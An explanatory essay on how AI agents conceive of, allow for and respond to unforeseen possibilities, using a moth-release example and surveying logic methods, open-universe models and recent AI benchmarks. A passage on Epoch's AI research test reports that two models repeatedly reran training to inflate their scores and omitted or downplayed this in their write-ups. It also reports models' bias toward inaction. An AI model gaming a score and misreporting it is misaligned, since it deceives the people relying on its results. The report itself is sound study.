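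Circumscription helps an agent respond to a new possibility once someone has stated it and said why it matters, but it doesn't help the agent conceive of the possibility, and it gives no reason to hold anything back in case there is one. Suppose the conservationist follows the rule "a moth that eats the cactus is safe to release unless something about it is abnormal". None of her facts implies that anything is abnormal, so she releases the moth. Her "something" resembles a catch-all, but she assumes that nothing falls under it until a fact implies otherwise.

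McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that outside puzzles it is a conjecture. A cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

The designer also has to choose what the program should assume to be as rare as possible, and a poor choice can produce surprising errors. In McCarthy's system, most things can't fly, so every bird counts as abnormal. If the program can also decide which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries, it minimises abnormality by concluding that there are no birds.

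### Objects that nobody has listed

A closed-world program also assumes that it has a name for every object. Russell (2014), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, gives the example of a system given only the facts that William's father is Bill and Junior's father is Bill. Under the closed-world assumption, Bill has exactly two children. Without it, he could have one, if William and Junior are the same person, or any larger number.

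Open-universe probability models assign probabilities to these answers. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, presented a language for writing them. A model in this language describes a random process that builds a possible world, and some of its steps add objects to the world. One of Russell's examples concerns houses in an area prone to earthquakes:

1. Draw the number of geological fault regions, which is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3.
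2. Give each region an earthquake with probability 0.002.
3. Draw the number of houses in each region, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4.
4. Have each house burgled with probability 0.003.

In Russell's small model, a world with two regions, one house in each, no earthquakes, and a burglary in the second house only has a probability of 1/3 × 0.998² × (1/5)² × 0.997 × 0.003, or about 0.00004. Once Russell adds burglar alarms, the model allows more than 300 million worlds.

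Such a model can infer that an object exists from the traces it leaves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an underground explosion has occurred in the last hour. Each of three stations picks up a signal with probability 0.8 if there was an explosion and 0.1 if there wasn't, and all three have picked one up. (The numbers are made up.) The probability of an explosion is now

0.01 × 0.8³ / (0.01 × 0.8³ + 0.99 × 0.1³) = 0.00512 / 0.00611 = 84%

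NET-VISA uses this kind of reasoning to look for nuclear tests, although about 90% of the signals it receives are false alarms. Russell reports that in 2009 the United Nations' automatic system missed 27.4% of seismic events of magnitude 3 to 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%.

The designers hadn't listed those particular events, but they had told the program that seismic events exist and what signals they produce, so the events weren't unknown unknowns in the full sense. Milch and Russell (2007) explain in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages* that a model in this language begins by declaring its types of object, which in their example are researchers, publications and citations. From messy reference lists, the program can infer that there is a researcher nobody has told it about, but it can't infer that conferences exist, even though the same unfamiliar phrases keep appearing after the titles.

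Milch and Russell described inventing new types and relations as an open problem. Programs could already group similar objects and treat the groups as a new type, but the designer had already decided what role that type would play in the model. Seven years later, Russell wrote that little was known about how to make learning new predicates and functions computationally feasible.

Open-universe models are nevertheless a real advance in allowing for what one hasn't conceived. Suppose the conservationist's model includes an unknown number of other plants that the moth eats. The number is 0 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.2, and each plant has a 0.4 chance of being a native species. The probability that the moth eats at least one native plant is then

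0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.12 + 0.128 = 0.248

If eating a native plant makes the moth a pest, this is just above the 0.22 at which she should change her mind, so she would keep the moth in its box without naming any native plant. But someone would have had to include "other plants the moth eats" in the model, and she hadn't thought of that possibility.

### An agent that learns new words

Unlike programs that use either of these methods, the agent in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) can enlarge its own vocabulary. The paper's running example is a barley farm. At first the agent knows about two things it can choose (grain and fertiliser), two conditions it can observe beforehand (soil type and rainfall) and a few results, such as yield and protein. It has no concept of temperature, fungus or fungicide.

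The agent stores what it knows in a decision network, a diagram with a node for each action, each uncertain quantity and the reward, and arrows showing what influences what. The network holds the same information as a decision table in a more compact form. Each season the agent observes the conditions and usually takes the action that scores best, though occasionally it acts at random to learn. It then sees the results and receives a reward.

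It can discover that something is missing in three ways. The simplest is a reward that its network can't explain:

| | Yield | Protein | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An earlier harvest** | High | High | 1 |
| **This harvest** | High | High | 0.5 |

If only yield and protein mattered, these two rewards would be equal. They aren't, so something else must matter, and the agent asks a human expert what it is. The expert might answer "bad publicity".

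Contradictory advice is another clue. If the expert once said that one action was better than another, and now says the reverse in what looks like the same situation, the situations must differ in some way the agent can't represent. The agent asks what was different, and may learn that the temperature was high. The expert also sometimes volunteers advice when the agent has been doing badly. If the expert says, "It would have been better to apply pesticide," the agent learns of an action it didn't know it could take.

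In the first two cases, the agent knows that it is unaware of something before it knows what. Logicians had trouble fitting this kind of knowledge into their models, but here the agent gets it by comparing two numbers that should have matched and finding that they differ.

The agent then rebuilds its network according to four rules:

- **Consistency.** The arrows must not form a loop, the probabilities must obey the usual laws, and the preferences must not contradict one another.
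- **Satisfaction.** Anything that the evidence shows to be possible must be possible in the network, however rare it is.
- **Minimality.** The network should be as simple as the evidence allows. The agent draws a distinction or an arrow only if it has a reason to.
- **Conservativity.** The agent should change its set of hypotheses as little as it can.

The agent must always obey the first two. The others are defaults. Without them, the agent would have far too many networks to choose from, since it could always add another variable.

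Conservativity resembles the rules that philosophers and economists have proposed for revising credences. Suppose the agent has three theories about what influences the yield, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expert mentions an influence that only the second and third include. The agent drops the first theory and raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

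A new variable is harder to deal with than a new action, because the agent has no record of the variable's past values. After it hears about temperature, it can measure the temperature at every later harvest but can't find out how hot the earlier ones were. With a new action such as applying fungicide, the agent knows it never took the action before hearing about it, because it can't apply fungicide by accident.

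Innes and colleagues tested the agent on randomly generated decision problems. It learned the best policy even when it began without variables critical to success. A version that ignored the rule of satisfaction did worse.

These results are good for responding to a discovery, but the expert, not the agent, conceives every new concept. She knows the complete true network, never makes a mistake, and introduces at most one new word at a time. The agent can also observe what a new word refers to as soon as it hears the word. Innes and colleagues admit that a human teacher would sometimes be wrong, and plan to relax the assumption that the expert never makes mistakes.

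The test for unexplained rewards also depends on the same circumstances always producing the same reward. A real farmer who earns half as much from one harvest as from a similar earlier one may just have sold in a bad market, and would be wrong to conclude from this alone that the world contains something new.

The agent also makes no allowance for surprises, since it chooses as if its network were complete until a clue appears. That may be tolerable for a farmer with many harvests ahead, who can recover from losing one. But the conservationist releases her moth only once, and she would get her first clue, an unexplained reward, only when the damage was done.

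### Testing agents on hidden changes

An agent that learns from a perfect teacher might do much worse when the world changes and nobody explains why. In 2019 DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to study this problem. DARPA divided it into detecting a change, characterising it, and adapting to it.

The test environments included Monopoly and a world based on Minecraft. Some teams built the agents, while others designed the changes and kept them secret so that nobody could program an agent to expect a particular one. An agent played normally at first, then the objects or rules changed without warning. In some tests the agent was told when the change came, so the testers could measure how well it adapted even if it was bad at noticing it.

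Detection and adaptation need separate scores because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. An agent that reports a change in every game will never miss one, so testers also have to count false alarms. To see how adaptation is measured, suppose an agent wins 80% of its games before a change, 30% just after it and 60% eventually. It has regained 30 of the 50 percentage points it lost. Another agent might drop only to 60% and stay there because it always kept some money in reserve, so it ends up with the same win rate without having adapted.

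Novelty also needs a definition. If someone secretly loads the dice in Monopoly, the world has changed, but each roll looks normal and only a long record of rolls would reveal the difference. If someone repaints the board, the change is easy to see, but the agent has no reason to rethink its strategy. A rule that is new to the agent may also be familiar to the other players. A good detector should respond to changes that affect what the agent ought to do, and it can't always identify them by how different things look.

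Detecting and adapting are both part of responding. Characterising is closer to conceiving, although the agent does it after the change has happened and left evidence. Allowing for surprises improves an agent's score only indirectly, when its caution makes the initial drop smaller. The designers still supply the goal of the game, the agent's senses and the basic moves from which it must build a response.

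### Reasoning with possibility instead of probability

Nikolova's master's thesis, *Reasoning Under Possibility in Open-World Robotics* (2025), represents what a robot doesn't know using possibility theory, which gives each alternative a number from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (entirely plausible). A robot looking at an unclear object might give "can" 0.7, "bottle" 0.4 and "bag" 0.9. As with Shackle's ratings of surprise, the numbers don't have to add up to one.

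Nikolova's system receives descriptions of four images in an unknown order and has to work out what happened. It tries all 24 orders, infers what actions could have led from each image to the next, and picks the order that gives the most plausible story. A description may mention an object the system has not encountered before, but Nikolova wrote the catalogue of things, properties and actions in advance, and calls the system an early-stage implementation. This approach allows more room for missing knowledge, but it still relies on the catalogue's author and the source of the image descriptions to conceive of new possibilities.

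### A language model as the expert

Large language models could replace the all-knowing expert, the most unrealistic part of the barley experiment. They are trained on a great deal of writing about farming, pests and accidents, and can suggest variables, objects or actions that an agent's designer left out. If the conservationist asked a current model what might go wrong when she releases a moth to eat a cactus, it would very probably mention native plants. She could also ask before the release, whereas the barley agent asks about missing rewards only after it has received one it can't explain.

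This would count as her conceiving the possibility in time, even though the idea came from elsewhere. The same is true of a planning program that passes its goal to a language model and adds the suggested obstacles to its decision network.

But a language model doesn't meet the conditions that made the barley agent work. Innes and colleagues designed the conversation with the expert so that the agent would never add a variable that didn't belong, so it never had to remove one. Nikolova notes that language models help robots generalise their actions but also tend to hallucinate, or produce false statements that sound plausible. An agent that takes suggestions from a fallible source must be able to test them and drop the bad ones.

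Useless suggestions add computation even when they are true. The networks in the barley experiments had 21 variables, so each variable had 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of direct causes. Each extra variable doubles that number, so ten useless ones would multiply it by 1,024. A language model can keep making suggestions indefinitely, like McCarthy's irritating puzzle-solver, and an agent that took every possible leak and sea monster equally seriously would never cross the river.

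With such a source of suggestions, the hard part is deciding which ones deserve attention. A sensible agent would check those that are easy to check, such as whether the oars are in the boat. It would include in its calculation those that are plausible and would be harmful if true, and fall back on McCarthy's assumption of normality for the rest. Someone still has to give the agent the means to check, since the word "fungus" is of little use to a farm robot that cannot tell a diseased plant from a healthy one.

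The agent also can't tell from a long list of suggestions how much probability to reserve for what is missing, and a person who reads the list may become too confident that it is complete. The agent could estimate this probability from how often earlier lists missed something that happened. Suppose a language model listed possible harms before each of 40 releases, and 12 of the releases each caused one serious harm. If the lists included nine of those harms and missed three, this suggests a probability of about 3/40, or 7.5%, for the catch-all at the next release, which covers harms that neither the model nor the agent has named. The estimate is rough, and it holds only if the next release is like the earlier ones.

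## What tests of current AI systems show

Anyone who asks a language model what their plan has left out depends on the model to think of it. Newer models solve harder problems than older ones, but they aren't necessarily better at noticing what nobody has mentioned. Researchers have tested models with puzzles from psychology, games without instructions, questions that lack necessary information, and open research problems. Each kind of test covers part of what the conservationist needed to do.

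### Puzzles from the psychology laboratory

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models 150 puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. As the early models grew, they gave the tempting wrong answer more often, perhaps because the smallest ones didn't understand the questions well enough to make this mistake. The ChatGPT models, however, mostly answered correctly. They often wrote out their working first, but they stayed accurate when the researchers prevented this, which looks more like the well-trained intuition of some clever people than like reflection.

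Models have also done well on tests of consistency. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, had a model divide budgets between pairs of goods as the prices changed. Its choices count as consistent if some fixed set of preferences could explain them all. A shopper is inconsistent, for example, if she buys tea when tea and coffee cost the same, but coffee when tea is cheaper. The model was more consistent than the human participants, although its scores depended on the wording of the choices.

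Wording mattered more in a later study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, whereas people did not. A model with this bias may answer "no" both when asked whether someone should act and when asked whether she should refrain, so its advice depends on how the user words the question. The models also favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did.

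These models are now several generations old. Newer ones may do better, but good scores would be hard to interpret. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imagining and building wise machines* that published psychology tasks appear in models' training data, so testers have to keep the structure of a task and change its content. Even a new puzzle, like the rationality tests for people, is limited because the question contains everything needed to answer it.

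### Right once and right every time

Psychologists distinguish what people can do from what they are inclined to do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a model's best performance from its reliable performance. They repeatedly tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

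| Measure | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Correct at least once within a family | 100% |
| Correct consistently, across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The questions are also harder for models than a random set of easy ones, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once.

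The gap between the last two rows resembles the human one in some ways. When Meyer's team told people which puzzles they had got wrong, many could then solve them, so they had the ability but had not used it. A model that answers correctly on one try and wrongly on the next also has the ability. Letting models reason for longer helped much more on text and symbolic questions than on pictures. Some questions require a model to suppress the output it would naturally produce, much as the bat-and-ball puzzle requires people to suppress "10 cents".

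A thinking disposition is a stable tendency, but a model's answers can vary between runs just because it picks its words partly at random. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these may come from limited ability rather than a failure to check. Users can also often set how much effort a model makes, so how hard it thinks may not be due to its own disposition. The test therefore shows a gap between ability and performance, but only some of that gap seems to reflect disposition.

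More capable models seem to have a smaller gap between finding an answer once and finding it consistently. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model and 80.1 for the least reliable. If a model mentions native plants on nine tries out of ten, a conservationist who asks it only once what might go wrong has a one in ten chance of not hearing about them, so she would do well to ask more than once.

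### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the problem of missing possibilities. It is the third benchmark in a series that Chollet began to test how efficiently a system learns. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of legal actions at each step. Nobody tells it which squares form an object, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to experiment.

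The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people took the first time they played. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. It also loses marks for wasted actions, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that it completed 60% of the levels.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results from December. Each model has two scores because results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, while the other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

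| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** (December) | 81.2% | (not given) |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the loss of its earlier reasoning. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history instead of cutting it off raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some of the rise in scores between July and September may therefore be due to changes in the harness rather than better models.

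Zeng and colleagues changed more than memory. Their harness makes a model work roughly as a physicist would:

1. Decide which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. Write the rules of the game as a computer program.
3. Check the program against everything that has happened so far.
4. Plan by running the program, and revise it when the game does something unexpected.

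With this procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, but the researchers had it replay any game on which it scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did something similar without that harness. ARC Prize observed that it represented each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

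The best models can now form hypotheses that nobody has given them and drop the ones that fail. This is strong evidence that they can respond to a discovery, and some evidence that they can conceive of possibilities. But the games in these tests use only basic concepts, and people can solve all of them, so the agent never needs a wholly new concept.

The agent in ARC-AGI-3 also knows from the first screen that it doesn't know the rules, whereas the conservationist thought she knew them. DARPA's SAIL-ON tests were closer to her problem in that respect, because they changed the rules partway through. An experiment in ARC-AGI-3 also takes only some extra actions, while her first experiment was the release itself.

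### Questions that lack an answer

If a model is told that apples cost 50 cents each and is asked how much Maria paid, it should reply that it needs to know how many she bought. Polina Kirichenko, Mark Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected questions of this kind in *AbstentionBench*, along with questions that have false premises and questions whose answers nobody knows. They tested whether 20 models declined to answer when they should, using 20 datasets.

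AbstentionBench found that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining from questions that can't be answered. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most. One plausible reason is that this training rewards correct final answers and, if it uses only solvable problems, gives models no practice at recognising unsolvable ones. Careful instructions made the models abstain more often but did not remove the problem.

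Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang (2025) tested models on *QuestBench*, a set of problems that each lack one fact. The model has to choose the question that would supply it. The leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They struggled even with problems they could solve when given the missing fact, so their ability to solve a problem did not ensure that they could identify what it lacked.

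That is the clearest evidence in this area that models can get better at solving problems while their ability to recognize gaps lags behind. It dates from early 2025, and models have changed so much since then that it may not apply to current ones.

These tests also concern gaps that are easier to notice. Anyone who tries to do the sum in the apple problem will see that a number is missing. The conservationist's table had no empty cell, so a model given her two states, her credence of 0.9 and her utilities could calculate that she should release the moth without finding anything missing. Even a model that scored perfectly on both benchmarks might do this.

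### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing method for training language models and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

Epoch compared the results with a human-devised method that neither model had seen, from the recent paper *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns only whether each attempt succeeded. But a failed attempt often also produces an explanation, such as a program's error message. The human method turns that text into detailed guidance, so the model in effect teaches itself from its mistakes.

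GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If random variation gives identical runs a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

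Some later evidence suggests that having the idea was only part of the difficulty, because an agent must also be able to carry it out and not abandon it too soon. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra partly rebuilt it and got the highest score, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

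Other experiments had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran several models on an AI research task and found that none produced a fundamentally new method, although the better models chose and interpreted their experiments much more skilfully. MINT Research also reports that graders rejected papers AI agents wrote for CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project.

AI can invent some things. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and OpenAI's models produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 15% in Epoch's test, had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. According to the conjecture, if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. Nobody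 had found a proof before, so the model must have conceived of something new.

The difference may lie in how each task lets an agent test its ideas. With a conjecture, the agent knows exactly what to prove and can check each step of a proof by logic, so it can try many ideas and discard the bad ones with little effort. In Epoch's test, checking an idea took expensive training runs, and chance could make a useless method look good. Similarly, Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers think the best models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

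That condition excludes the conservationist, because she went wrong in formalising her problem. If somebody had given her the statement "prove that this moth will not become a pest", she would have known to look at the native plants. The ARC Prize team plans a new benchmark for early 2027 aimed at what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applications of known ones. It could reveal more about how well models conceive of possibilities, though asking an agent for a new idea already alerts it that it needs one.

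### Do machines need wisdom as well?

Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems have become smarter but not correspondingly wiser. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, including those where "one cannot exhaustively list possible outcomes" or assign them non-arbitrary probabilities.

They divide the strategies into two levels. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself, and include rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case". Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by finding the information a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense before acting on it. In one of their examples, a political consultant imagines that his candidate has lost the election and asks what might have caused it. A conservationist could do the same by imagining that the release has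 gone badly.

Johnson and colleagues argue that better problem-solving may not bring these strategies with it, mainly because training usually rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them. A confident guess that turns out right, for example, earns the same reward as a careful answer. They suggest training models first to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act on that. They also suggest making a model stop and reconsider whenever its confidence drops below some threshold.

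The abstention results fit this argument well, since reasoning training improved models' answers but made them worse at withholding answers. Epoch's results fit it less well. Owen and Bye report that, according to the transcripts, both models recognised that repeating runs would falsely inflate their scores but repeated them anyway. Better self-monitoring alone would not have prevented this, because the models monitored their work correctly but failed to control it, or perhaps were pursuing a good score rather than a good method. Owen and Bye think it is unclear how far this was cheating, confusion or incoherence.

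The opposing view is that metacognition comes with scale, usually meaning bigger models with more training. ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence for this view. In July, people had to build the physicist's procedure into a harness to get GPT-5.6 Sol above 95%. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down rules and revising its plans without that help. A supporter of Johnson's view could have cited the July result as proof that a model needs a separate system to manage its thinking, but the September result suggests otherwise. The stronger models also have a smaller reliability gap on *Humanity's First Exam*, which favours scaling.

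Still, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In a game, an agent that clings to a bad hypothesis loses moves and eventually the level. If training includes many tasks like that, rewarding outcomes will also reward good monitoring, and scaling will produce it. Training on questions that always have an answer doesn't reward noticing a gap. So scaling probably produces the kinds of metacognition that training tasks reward. Nobody has shown that it produces the kind needed for surprises that appear long after a decision, when it is too late for training to reward or penalize the choice that caused them.

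### What would test an allowance for surprises

None of these tests measures whether a model allows in advance for a possibility it hasn't conceived. The bat-and-ball puzzle doesn't penalize a model for keeping nothing in reserve, and Epoch's test gave models no reason to set aside computing time for a disaster. Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would show only that an agent learns quickly once it can see what its actions do.

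A suitable test could give a model many decisions like the conservationist's, each with some background but no mention of a particular danger. The model could release at once, run a small trial first or do nothing. Hidden harms would be common in some kinds of decision and rare in others, and the model could estimate how common from a record of earlier cases.

The island trial shows why the test would need both kinds of case. With a 0.3 chance of serious harm, the trial was the best option. If the chance is only 0.02 and the utilities stay the same, the trial scores about 75 and immediate release about 80, so immediate release is better. A model that accounted for how likely surprises were would choose the trial in the first case and immediate release in the second.

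A test with only dangerous cases would reward any model that hesitates about everything. This is a real risk because Cheung and her co-authors found that models favour inaction more than people do. Johnson and colleagues suggest a bias towards inaction as one strategy for a wise machine, but say it needs regulating. In their account, the machine has to find out which perspectives conflict and avoid overconfidence, because a general reluctance to act would let the cactus keep spreading.

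The testers would also have to invent new dangers. A current model's training data probably includes accounts of introduced species that became pests. If the model advised a trial before releasing a moth, the testers couldn't tell whether it had allowed for unknown dangers or was only drawing on those accounts.
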